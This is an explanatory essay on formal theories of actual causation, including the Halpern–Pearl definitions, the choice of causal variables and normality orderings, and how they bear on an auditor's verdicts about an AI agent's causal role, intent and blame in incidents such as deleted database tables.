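# How the choice of causal variables changes verdicts about an AI agent's intent and responsibility

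## Causes, means and side effects in a causal model

A causal model describes an event with a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. Philosophers and computer scientists use such models to make precise our everyday judgments about whether someone caused a harm, meant to cause it, and deserves blame for it. An auditor can use the same models to judge an AI agent. But two auditors who agree about everything that happened can still reach opposite verdicts because they described the event with different variables.

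The judgments concern particular events, so an audit needs claims about actual causes. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" names an actual cause, whereas "Smoking causes lung cancer" states a general tendency.

### The trolley and the loop

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander. The trolley's brakes have failed, its driver has fainted, and five workmen are on the track ahead. The bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where there is one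 workman.

In Thomson's loop variant, the side track circles back to meet the main line, so a trolley sent either way would reach the people on the other side if nothing stopped it. The five are thin, but their bodies together would stop the trolley before it reached the one, who is heavy enough to stop it alone before it reached the five. The switch and the number of deaths on each choice are the same as before.

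To see what has changed, suppose the lone workman vanishes just before the bystander acts. On the diverging tracks the five still live. On the loop they die, because there is no longer anything to stop the trolley. The rescue on the loop therefore needs the man, and the rescue on the diverging tracks does not. This is the contrast between a means, an outcome the agent brings about because it helps to achieve the goal, and a side effect, an outcome the agent causes, perhaps knowingly, that plays no part in why it acted. (Whether the loop rescue needs the man's death, or only his body in the way, is a harder question, and the answer turns out to depend on the choice of variables.)

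The doctrine of double effect holds that an agent may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that foreseeing a harm without intending it is never enough to excuse it. Foot gives two cases. In one, merchants sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous. In the other, unemployed gravediggers get hold of the same oil and sell it to create orders for graves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but Foot counts both groups as murderers. A supporter of the doctrine can agree, since earning a living doesn't justify either sale.

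Not everyone thinks the distinction between means and side effects matters much morally. Thomson doubted that an extra bit of track could make a major difference to what the bystander may do. But Foot's examples give a practical reason to care about the distinction, even though she ended up rejecting the doctrine of double effect. If the man on the narrow track finds a foothold and survives, the tram driver does not finish him off with a crowbar. But if a judge wants to appease a mob by executing an innocent man, and the man proves hard to hang, the judge must find another way to kill him. An agent that needs a harm will try again when the first attempt fails, which is worth knowing about an AI agent whatever one thinks of the ethics.

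### Variables, equations and interventions

The vanishing workman is an informal thought experiment. A causal model turns such experiments into calculations. Take a forest fire, the standard first example, in the version that Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use. There are three variables. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, ML is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. The set of values that a variable can take is its range, here just 0 and 1. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation for F is

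F = max(L, ML)

and if the fire needs both, it is

F = min(L, ML).

An exogenous variable U, which the model takes as given, determines whether there is lightning and whether the arsonist drops the match. Its value is a pair of digits, the first of which sets L and the second ML. L, ML and F are endogenous, which means that the model explains them. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context, so in the context (1,1) there is both lightning and a match. The model also takes background conditions as given, such as dry wood and enough oxygen. Only endogenous variables can be causes, so oxygen cannot count as a cause of the fire unless the modeler gives it an endogenous variable of its own.

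The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The values of L and ML determine the value of F, but setting F does not change L or ML. Similarly, low air pressure makes a barometer read low, but moving the needle does not change the air pressure.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. The modeler replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. The notation [ML ← 0] means "set ML to 0". In the context (1,1), this intervention gives F = max(1, 0) = 1 in the first model, so the forest still burns. In the second model it gives F = min(1, 0) = 0, so the forest survives. Both models fit what actually happened, which was lightning, a match and a fire, and they differ only in what would have happened otherwise.

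Causal models usually exclude feedback, so no variable affects itself through a chain of others. Given a context, a model without feedback has exactly one solution, which can be found by solving the equations in causal order.

### Where the but-for test breaks down

The but-for test is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. In a causal model, we apply the test with a single intervention, changing the act and checking whether the outcome changes too. If a fire needs both lightning and a match to start, each passes the test.

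The test fails when there is a backup. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with a rock of his own and would have thrown it if Suzy had not. Let ST, BT and BS stand for "Suzy throws", "Billy throws" and "bottle shatters", with the equations

BT = 1 − ST

BS = max(ST, BT).

In the actual context, ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. If we set ST to 0, Billy's equation gives BT = 1, and the bottle still shatters. Suzy's throw therefore did not cause the breakage according to the but-for test, even though hers was the only rock thrown. Backups like Billy are common in software. If a second agent stood ready to run the same destructive command, the agent that actually ran it would not count as a cause of the damage under the but-for test.

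### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The usual repair is a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) calls perhaps the most prominent current definition of actual causality. The simplest of its several versions is the modified one, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015). It repeats the but-for question while holding some of the actual facts fixed.

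Some notation first. M is the model and u the context. X = x is the candidate cause, where X may be one variable or several, and φ is the outcome. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in the given model and context, and ¬φ means that φ does not occur. X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both really happened.
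- AC2: There is a set W of other endogenous variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different, and the variables in W had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have occurred.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

AC3 is there to remove padding. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping a cigarette and sneezing.

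AC2 is the main condition. For Suzy, we can choose W to contain only BT, whose actual value is 0 because Billy did not throw. If ST is set to 0 while BT is kept at 0, then BS = max(0, 0) = 0 and the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so anything that passes the but-for test also counts as a cause here.

Halpern and Pass defend freezing Billy in place, which can look ad hoc, with a case where people have good reason to do the same thing. In their example, a loan applicant's gender affects the decision by two routes, through salary and through the lender's view of how reliable the applicant is. Someone who thinks that a lender may consider salary but not perceived reliability will want to know how gender affects the decision through salary alone. They can find out by holding perceived reliability at its actual value and varying gender,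 a method that AC2 generalizes.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) sets out the older version, which is more permissive because it lets the other variables take values they did not actually have. In the forest example, either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, and both occur. To test whether the lightning is a cause, the 2005 version allows the auditor to suppose that the arsonist kept the match in his pocket (ML = 0). The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, the match is also a cause.

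Without a limit on that freedom, almost anything could count as a cause, so the 2005 version splits AC2 into two parts. Part (a) is the but-for test under the imagined circumstances. Part (b) restores the candidate cause to its actual value and requires the outcome to occur even if only some of the imagined changes are made and any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.

An example shows why the definition includes the words "only some". A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C does. The 2001 version of the definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because it let one imagine that B fired and C did not. The 2005 version requires the auditor to also test the change to C alone. In that case nobody fires and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading correctly fails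 part (b).

The modified version needs no such restriction, because it holds the variables in W only at their actual values. But its result for the forest fire is different. If the match is held at its actual value of 1, the fire still happens without the lightning, and if the lightning is held fixed, the fire still happens without the match. Only the lightning and match together are therefore a cause, and each alone is "part of a cause".

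The choice between the 2005 and modified versions makes little difference in the forest example. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the modified version, and an auditor who reads the results that way will get much the same answer from both. The versions differ more in other cases. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Neither version makes B's two voters causes of A's victory. If a third candidate, C, is added and gets no votes, the 2005 version does make them causes. It allows a scenario in which eight of A's supporters move to C, for a count of 9, 2 and 8. If one of B's voters also moved to C, A and C would tie, so in that scenario A's win depends on that voter staying with B. The modified version rules out this scenario because those eight supporters did not in fact move.

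That seems to favor the modified version. But Halpern and Pearl argued in 2005 that some genuine causes show up only when other variables take values they didn't actually have, and it does sound odd to deny that a lightning bolt capable of burning down the forest was, by itself, a cause of the fire. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, so he instead tries to show that a definition is useful. An auditor should at least say which version produced the verdict, especially when each of two agents did enough to cause the harm alone.

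### Three questions for an audit

An auditor wants to know first whether the act caused the harm, then whether the agent intended the harm and how far the agent is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat these as separate components of moral responsibility and deliberately offer no formula for combining them.

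An agent can cause an outcome without intending it, or without deserving much blame for it. A surgeon removes part of a cancerous lung, knowing that the operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The surgeon caused the death and chose to operate, but did not intend the patient to die. When a fishing fleet exhausts its stock, each crew that overfished is part of the cause, but a crew with good reason to believe that the others would overfish regardless of what it did may deserve little blame.

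Causation, intention and blame also call for different evidence. Causation concerns what actually happened. Intention depends on what the agent believed and wanted when it acted, and the formal test is, roughly, whether it would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome. Blame depends on how likely the harm was, judged before the act and compared with the alternatives, and on how burdensome those alternatives would have been. A log of events might be enough to establish causation but provide almost no evidence about intention or blame.

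All three answers depend on the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call intention "very much model dependent" and say the same is true of causality and blameworthiness. Halpern and Pearl had already accepted that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one. They regard this as a strength because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the event, which lawyers routinely argue about.

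Facts can settle part of that argument. As Halpern and Hitchcock explain, once the modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle an experiment could check them. An auditor who writes max where the correct equation has min has made a mistake. The choice of variables is harder to defend, because the world does not determine a uniquely correct set.

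## Choosing the variables and their values

The example of Suzy and Billy shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose that this time Billy doesn't wait to see what Suzy does, and both throw rocks at the bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first, and a moment later Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Most people would say that Suzy's throw shattered the bottle and Billy's did not. Courts face the same problem in a case that Halpern and Pearl mention, where two fires are advancing on a house and fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have. Many juries would call fire A the cause, even though the house would have burned down without it.

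### One bottle, two models

A coarse model of the rock-throwing keeps the endogenous variables ST, BT and BS from the earlier example. Billy no longer waits for Suzy, so the only equation linking them is

BS = max(ST, BT).

Both children throw, so all three variables equal 1. The equation is correct, but it has the same form as the one for the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start, so the verdicts follow the same pattern. Under the 2005 version of the HP definition, each throw is a cause by itself. Under the modified version, the two throws together are a cause, and each throw is only part of that cause.

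Neither version singles out Suzy, and no other definition could do so from this model alone, because swapping the names ST and BT leaves the equation and the actual values unchanged. The model would fit equally well if both rocks hit at the same instant, and it would then be reasonable to call both throws causes.

To tell the stories apart, Halpern and Hitchcock add two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations of this fine model are

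SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH).

The middle equation means that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit first. In the actual context, BH is 0 and the other four variables are 1.

Under the modified version, we can hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Then SH is 0, so BS = max(0, 0) = 0, and Suzy's throw is a cause by itself. Setting only BT to 0 doesn't save the bottle, because Suzy's rock still hits. Billy's throw isn't part of a larger cause either. Any change that saves the bottle has to stop Suzy's rock, and with BH held at 0, stopping it is enough, so the minimality condition excludes Billy's throw.

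The 2005 version gives the same verdict but takes more steps. If we suppose that Billy did not throw, the bottle shatters when Suzy throws and survives when she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. To make the shattering depend on Billy's throw, we have to suppose that Suzy did not throw. This satisfies part (a) of the second condition, but part (b) requires the bottle to shatter even if some of the remaining variables return to their actual values. If BH returns to 0, no rock hits the bottle and it survives, so Billy's throw fails part (b) and is not a cause.

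The two models predict the same outcome for the bottle whichever children we make throw, so an auditor who experimented only with the throws would never find a fault in the coarse model. Suppose two AI agents each send a command to delete the same database table, and the first command to arrive deletes it. A model with variables only for the two commands and the missing table will implicate both agents equally. The auditor needs another variable for which command arrived first, whose value is often in a server log.

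### Enough variables and enough values

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from the example that to argue that one candidate was the cause rather than its rival, a modeler needs a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. The variable can concern timing, but it doesn't have to. Lawyers already argue this way. To show that A's shot killed the victim rather than B's, they might present evidence that the bullet entered from the left, when B's would have entered from the right.

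They also suspect that adding variables changes the verdicts only if it changes the pattern of causal paths, though they offer no proof. In the forest fire, we could insert a small brush fire between the lightning and the main fire, and there would still be two causal paths to the main fire. In the rock-throwing case, the new variables add a path, so Suzy's throw affects the bottle both directly and by keeping Billy's rock from hitting it.

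A model can also have the right variables but too few values for them. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. The soldiers are trained to obey any superior officer, and the higher-ranking one if orders conflict. If each officer's variable is 1 for an order to march and 0 for no order, the orders can never conflict in the model, so it can't represent the major's higher rank. Adding a third value, 2, for some other order fixes this. The soldiers then march if the major's variable is 1 and the sergeant's is 2, but not if the values are reversed.

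The extra value changes the verdict under the modified version. With two values, the case has the same form as the coarse rock-throwing model, so the two orders are jointly a cause. With three, changing the major's order from 1 to 2 is enough to stop the march, while no change to the sergeant's order makes any difference, so the major's order is a cause by itself and the sergeant's is not part of one. Under the 2005 version, both orders are still causes, because we can suppose that the major gave no order, and then the march depends on the sergeant. AI agents often work under similarly ranked instructions, with an operator's rules placed above a user's requests. An auditor who records only whether each party gave an instruction will miss this ranking.

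The number of values a variable needs depends on the other variables in the model. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck, so that a normal push won't open it but a solid push will. To explain why the door opened, a variable P needs only two values, 1 for a solid push and 0 for anything less. But if the homeowner also forgot to disarm a security alarm that any push sets off, P needs three values, for no push, a normal push and a solid push. With only two, P = 0 covers both a normal push, which triggers the alarm, and no push, which does not, so no equation can correctly relate the alarm to P. Likewise, an auditor who adds a second harm to a model may have to divide the agent's act into more values.

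A variable's values can also rest on an assumption. The but-for test oddly makes Jones's birth a cause of his sudden death at 79, because he would not have died had he never been born. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the usual variable for such a death has two values, "Jones dies then" and "Jones goes on living", and both apply only if he was born. The variable has no value for a world without Jones, so his birth cannot be a cause in the model. An auditor can make a similar assumption by accident. If the variable for the harm has the values "the agent gave a dangerous answer" and "the agent gave a safe answer", neither fits a world in which the company never released the agent. Testing whether the release was a cause requires a third value for no answer.

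### What belongs in one variable and what needs two

Logically dependent events should be represented by one variable rather than several. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. Saying it loudly logically requires saying it, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. If a model had one variable for whether she says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly, an intervention could set the first to 0 and the second to 1. Martha would then say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", which is meaningless. A single variable with values for silence, a quiet greeting and a loud one avoids this problem. "The agent deleted files" and "the agent deleted customer files" should likewise be represented by a single variable.

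The opposite mistake is to put independent events into one variable. Suppose we replace SH and BH with a single variable H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. H can represent what actually happened, since exactly one rock hit, but it can't represent both rocks hitting or neither. We need the case in which neither hits to show that Suzy's throw was a cause. Without it, the shattering does not depend on her throw under any contingency, so the model does not count her throw as a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

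It is not always obvious which events are independent. A train is heading for a station, and an engineer throws a switch that sends it down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station and the train arrives on schedule. Did throwing the switch cause the arrival? We could use only a variable S for the switch, or add LT and RT for whether the train takes the left or right track. But a train cannot be on both tracks at once, so LT and RT are arguably not independent. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend LB and RB instead, for whether each track is blocked, since either, both or neither could be. Working through the definitions gives these verdicts on the switch:

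| Variables besides the arrival | 2005 version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| S | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| S, LT, RT | Cause | Cause |
| S, LB, RB | Cause | Not a cause |

With S alone, the train arrives whatever the engineer does. With LT and RT, we can hold RT at its actual value of 0 and undo the switch, which leaves the train on neither track, so it never arrives. The switch becomes a cause only because the train has vanished. With LB and RB, the 2005 version lets us suppose that the right track was blocked, in which case the arrival does depend on the switch. The modified version keeps the right track clear, as it actually was. (A normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how typical or proper they are, can exclude the blocked track from the 2005 version as well.)

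Events that might happen at different times also need separate variables. A careless camper will visit a forest in early June unless there is a fire there in May. If the trip goes ahead, the camper will leave a campfire unattended and the forest will burn. Let C stand for the trip and F for a forest fire at any time. The trip requires that there be no fire, so C = 1 − F, and the trip leads to a fire, so F = C. These equations have no solution. Giving F three values, for no fire, a May fire and a June fire, produces a solution but also an absurdity, because an intervention that started a fire in June would make the camper set off at the beginning of the month. The model works with one variable for each month, F₁ for May and F₂ for June:

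C = 1 − F₁

F₂ = C × (1 − F₁).

Now only a fire in May affects the camper's plans. An auditor has the same problem when they use one variable for "the database is corrupted" but the agent's response to one corruption caused another.

### What the world settles and what the modeler decides

This guidance still leaves room for choice. After a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all four answers reasonable, and each follows from a suitable choice of variables. The four experts could still agree about what would have happened with a better road or a sober driver.

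Halpern and Hitchcock call the choice of variables partly subjective and the equations objective. A verdict about an actual cause depends on both, so it is partly subjective too. Many philosophers would disagree. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the prevailing view is that philosophers analyze causation much as chemists analyze the structure of a molecule. But the choice of variables is only partly subjective, because poor variables lead to equations with no solution, meaningless interventions or wrong predictions, and an opponent can attack a model on any of those grounds.

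The philosopher James Woodward has tried to explain what makes some variables better than others. One requirement is that it should be clear what an intervention on the variable would involve. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, attributes this requirement to Woodward among others and illustrates it with total cholesterol. In a hypothetical trial, diet keeps one group of patients at a high level and another at a medium level, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it. A medium total could come from medium levels of both, or from low HDL and high LDL. "Set total cholesterol to medium" therefore describes several interventions with different effects. This ambiguity would remain even in a trial with no confounding or random error.

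An auditor could easily make this mistake with a variable for how much access an agent had. More access might mean permission to read more files, which could help the agent notice an error, or permission to change them, which lets it do damage. Dong adds that a variable unsuitable for studying one effect can still suit another. For example, access might be too vague to explain the damage but clear enough to explain the electricity bill.

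Woodward also requires what McDonald, in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, describes as independent fixability. This means that each variable can be set to any of its values without forcing another variable, for non-causal reasons, to take a particular value. Martha's two variables fail this test, and so do LT and RT. Other things being equal, Woodward prefers variables that people can actually manipulate and measure, and whose causal relations hold across a wide range of circumstances. In Woodward's view, once someone has decided to look for causal explanations, the nature of the system determines which variables are good for finding them. The modeler therefore has less freedom than the word "subjective" suggests, although two auditors can still be interested in different parts of the same incident.

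### Which possibilities are open

The claim that the world determines the equations needs a qualification of its own. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald asks when a model is accurate about a situation. The actual values must be right, and the counterfactual claims that follow from the equations must be true. The variables must also meet three conditions much like the ones above:

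- exclusivity: the values of a single variable rule each other out
- exhaustivity: those values cover all the alternatives
- distinctness: different variables represent distinct things.

McDonald argues that a model can meet these standards or fail them depending on which background facts we treat as fixed.

Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Suppose a model of this case has the equation "Alice pecks if and only if the chip is red". The equation is correct if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because every red chip in the yard is scarlet, but it is wrong if the chip could have been any color, because Alice would ignore other shades of red. No experiment can settle whether the equation is correct until someone specifies which possibilities are open. McDonald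 calls this specification a modal profile.

Whether two events belong in one variable or two depends on which possibilities we allow for. Suppose two lamps share a switch, and the first is on when the switch is up and the second when it is down. With the existing wiring, the lamps can never be on together, so the two events belong in a single variable. If we allow for the possibility of adding a wire so that both can be on at once, we need two variables.

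This matters because many theories hold that one event caused another if it did so in at least one suitable model. McDonald gives an example of how this rule can go wrong. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. Suppose that the greenhouse is open only while the tearoom is serving biscuits, and that the two are too far apart for him to visit both. If we treat the opening hours and the palace layout as fixed, "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" can be the two values of one variable, and eating biscuits is a cause of the plant's death in the resulting model. The rule then implies that eating biscuits actually killed the plant. McDonald adds a case in which the biscuits give the Prince a stomachache, and in a similar model his failure to water the plant is a cause of the stomachache.

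McDonald's solution is to state causal claims relative to a modal profile. Eating biscuits caused the plant's death given the opening hours and the layout, but not given that the Prince could have done both. Once we fix the profile, what caused what is no longer up to us. Causation therefore remains real, even though no causal structure is uniquely correct.

McDonald argues that no model can be complete, in reply to the objection that causal verdicts are relative to a model only because the models used are small. Hausman, Stern and Weinberger have argued that in some physical systems a change in the initial conditions changes the causal structure itself, which no single model can represent. Even if a complete model were possible, an auditor would never have one, so the auditor should record which background facts the model treats as fixed. Suppose a rate limit allows an agent one request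 an hour, and the agent uses its request to send a newsletter when it should have renewed a security certificate. An auditor who treats the limit as fixed will conclude that sending the newsletter caused the certificate to lapse, but that conclusion no longer follows if the operator could have raised the limit.

### A redundant variable that removes a cause

We might at least hope that adding a variable that is logically redundant would make no difference. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, show that it can. Engineers use fault trees to break down the failure of a system into failures of its parts, joined by AND and OR gates. The example is a "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht, where an underwater camera films fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public can watch online and ring a virtual bell, or the lock operator can watch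 the camera directly. The lock fails to open (LF) if the electricity fails (EF), or if both the public (PF) and the operator (OF) fail to act:

LF = max(EF, min(PF, OF)).

Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator notices them. Then EF = 1, PF = 1 and OF = 0, and the lock stays shut. The original 2001 version of the HP definition counts the public's failure as a cause, even though it seems irrelevant, because the definition lets us imagine that the power was on and the operator had also missed the fish.

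Adding a variable AF for "the alert fails", with AF = min(PF, OF) and LF = max(EF, AF), leaves the system's logic unchanged, but the public's failure is no longer a cause. Even the 2001 version requires the outcome to persist when variables on the path from the cause return to their actual values. The actual value of AF is 0, because the operator did notice the fish. With the power on and AF back at 0, the lock opens.

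The extra variable improved the verdict here, but it would have been unnecessary under the 2005 version, which does not count the public's failure as a cause in either model. However, Caltais and colleagues give another pair of logically equivalent trees on which the newer version also gives different verdicts. In one tree, the system fails if event e₁ occurs or if e₁ and e₂ both occur, which is equivalent to failing if e₁ occurs. The newer version does not count e₂ as a cause of the failure in that tree, but does in the equivalent one.

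For example, suppose a service goes down (O) if a disk fails (D), or if a disk fails while an alarm is muted (M), so that O = max(D, A), where A = min(D, M). The disk has failed and the alarm is muted. Muting the alarm makes no difference to the service and is not a cause of the outage. Now suppose we add a variable G for "the service loses its storage", with G = D and O = max(G, A). Under the 2005 version, we can set G to 0 even though the disk failed. The outage then depends on whether the alarm is muted, so muting it becomes a cause. There are three causal paths to the outage both before and after we add G, so this is a counterexample to Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition that only a change in the pattern of paths can change a verdict.

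Caltais and colleagues do not see this sensitivity as a flaw, because a variable in the middle of a causal model represents a real event or subsystem, which might fail for reasons the modeler overlooked. Including AF allows for the alert failing even if the public and the operator both did their jobs. By that standard, G belongs in the model only if the service could really keep its storage when the disk fails, or lose it when the disk is fine. An auditor should be able to say how that might happen before adding such a variable.

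The modified version offers more protection. Caltais and colleagues prove that under this version, which basic failures count as causes depends only on the logic of the fault tree, not on how its gates are arranged. So if an auditor can describe an incident with AND and OR gates alone, a redundant gate won't change the verdict on the basic failures. But this result doesn't cover Suzy and Billy, because her hit prevents his, and a tree with only AND and OR gates cannot represent one event preventing another. The modified version could therefore give different verdicts on the two rock-throwing models even though the models agree about every combination of throws.

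### Depending less on one model

Some recent definitions try to reduce the dependence on a single exact model. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that we make claims about actual causes because they help us learn and communicate causal models. Someone who is still learning a model shouldn't be fully confident in it, since it may only be the simplest one that fits the data so far. Beckers therefore also considers simplified versions of the model, and counts one event as an actual cause of another if the second depends on the first in some suitable simplification.

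To simplify a model, Beckers removes some of the arrows that show which variables directly affect which. The fine rock-throwing model has an arrow from BH to BS, because whether Billy's rock hits affects whether the bottle shatters. Without this arrow, the bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, but if her rock misses, BS can be either 0 or 1. So in this simpler model, the bottle might have survived if Suzy had not thrown, and Beckers considers this enough to make her throw a cause.

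Each removal of an arrow must completely end some variable's influence on another, preserve every dependence that holds in the actual situation, and create as little new dependence as possible. For example, we can't incriminate Billy by removing the arrow from SH to BS, because Suzy's hit would still influence the bottle through BH.

This makes the verdict less sensitive to mistakes about the arrows, and it gives a reason for ignoring Billy as a backup, where other definitions often rely on intuitions about examples. But every simplification uses the variables the modeler chose at the start. In the coarse model, the two throws play identical roles, so Beckers's definition has to treat them alike. That model has no variable for whose rock hit the bottle, and removing arrows cannot add one.

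In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass restate the key features of the HP definition so that they apply to any model in which counterfactual claims are true or false, with or without structural equations. The restated definition also allows causes that the original cannot handle, such as a belief, or the fact that at least one of two agents sent a command. This could be useful in an audit, where an agent's false belief may be the most natural thing to blame.

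The auditor still has to choose which facts to include in the description of the event. To clear Billy, we need to be able to hold fixed the fact that his rock did not hit the bottle. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle shattered, nothing in it distinguishes him from Suzy.

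## Choosing what counts as normal and when to stop adding variables

Even a model with correct equations can give a verdict that hardly anyone accepts. For example, an assassin carrying a lethal poison decides not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard then adds an antidote that would have neutralized the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival.

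Let A be 1 if the assassin adds no poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The equation is

VS = max(A, B)

and all three variables equal 1. This is the coarse rock-throwing model with different labels. Under the 2005 version of the HP definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because we can suppose that the assassin did add the poison, and then the victim lives only if the bodyguard adds the antidote. Under the modified version, the antidote and the assassin's restraint are jointly a cause, so the antidote is still part of one.

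*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) calls this the problem of isomorphism. Two stories can share the same equations and actual values but people judge them differently, so a definition that uses only equations and values must get one of them wrong. The problem comes up whenever an auditor assesses a precaution against a threat that never arrived. If an agent scans uploads for malware and nobody uploads any, the scan did not prevent an infection, but a model like the one above would give it some of the credit.

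### Ranking possible situations

Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ordering to the model. They call a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables a world, and they rank worlds by how typical or proper they are. The notation s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Two worlds are incomparable, rather than equally normal, when each has the more typical value for a different variable and we have no reason to give either variable priority. The equations alone still determine what would happen under an intervention.

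Halpern and Hitchcock add one requirement to the definition of a cause. To show that an event caused an outcome, we need a world in which the event is different and the outcome does not occur. They call this world a witness, and it must be at least as normal as the actual world. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people imagining how an event could have gone differently tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. For example, someone who always leaves work at 5:30 and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic will blame the traffic, even though leaving at 5:20 would also have got them home on time.

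The only witness for the antidote as a cause is the world in which the assassin adds poison, the bodyguard adds nothing and the victim dies. People typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee, so this world is less typical than the actual one because it has the poison and more typical because it lacks the antidote. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, so the witness is not allowed and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either.

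This verdict depends on how the worlds are ranked. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock had tried a simpler ordering that gives each world a number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. Worlds with neither poison nor antidote get 0, worlds with one of them get 1, and worlds with both get 2. They concluded that the antidote is not a cause, but their ranking implies that it is, because the actual world and the witness both get 1, and the witness need only be at least as normal as the actual world. An auditor who scores worlds by counting unusual events could easily make the same mistake.

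The same paper gives an example about omissions. Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors, and the one assigned to him forgets to give him his medication. He would have been well the next day if any of the 100 had treated him, so the equations do not distinguish between the 100 omissions. But doctors typically treat only their own patients. A world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy is therefore more normal than the actual world, and a world in which another doctor steps in is less normal, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. An auditor could reason the same way about a platform where a hundred agents had permission to restart a failed service but only one was on call.

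Normality also explains why we rarely call oxygen the cause of a fire. Even if the modeler gives oxygen its own variable, a world without oxygen is much less normal than ours, so it cannot serve as a witness. In a laboratory chamber normally kept free of oxygen, the world without oxygen would be the more normal one, so the oxygen could be a cause.

### Better and worse causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to grade causes. An event may have several witnesses, so they compare candidate causes by each one's most normal witness. The more normal that witness is, the more willing they expect people to be to call the event a cause. On their account, when people name a single cause, they name the candidate whose witness is the most normal.

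Some of the evidence for this comes from an experiment that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. Participants read about a philosophy department where the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take the pens too, despite repeated emails from the receptionist. One day an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did.

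Neither pen was more necessary than the other. If PT and AT stand for the professor and the assistant taking a pen, and PO for the problem, then PO = min(PT, AT), and each act passes the but-for test. But the participants agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 and added a version in which professors were also allowed to take pens. Halpern and Hitchcock report these average ratings:

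| Experiment | Scale | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professor breaks the rule | −3 to 3 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professor breaks the rule | 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, both may take pens | 1 to 7 | 3.0 | 3.53 |

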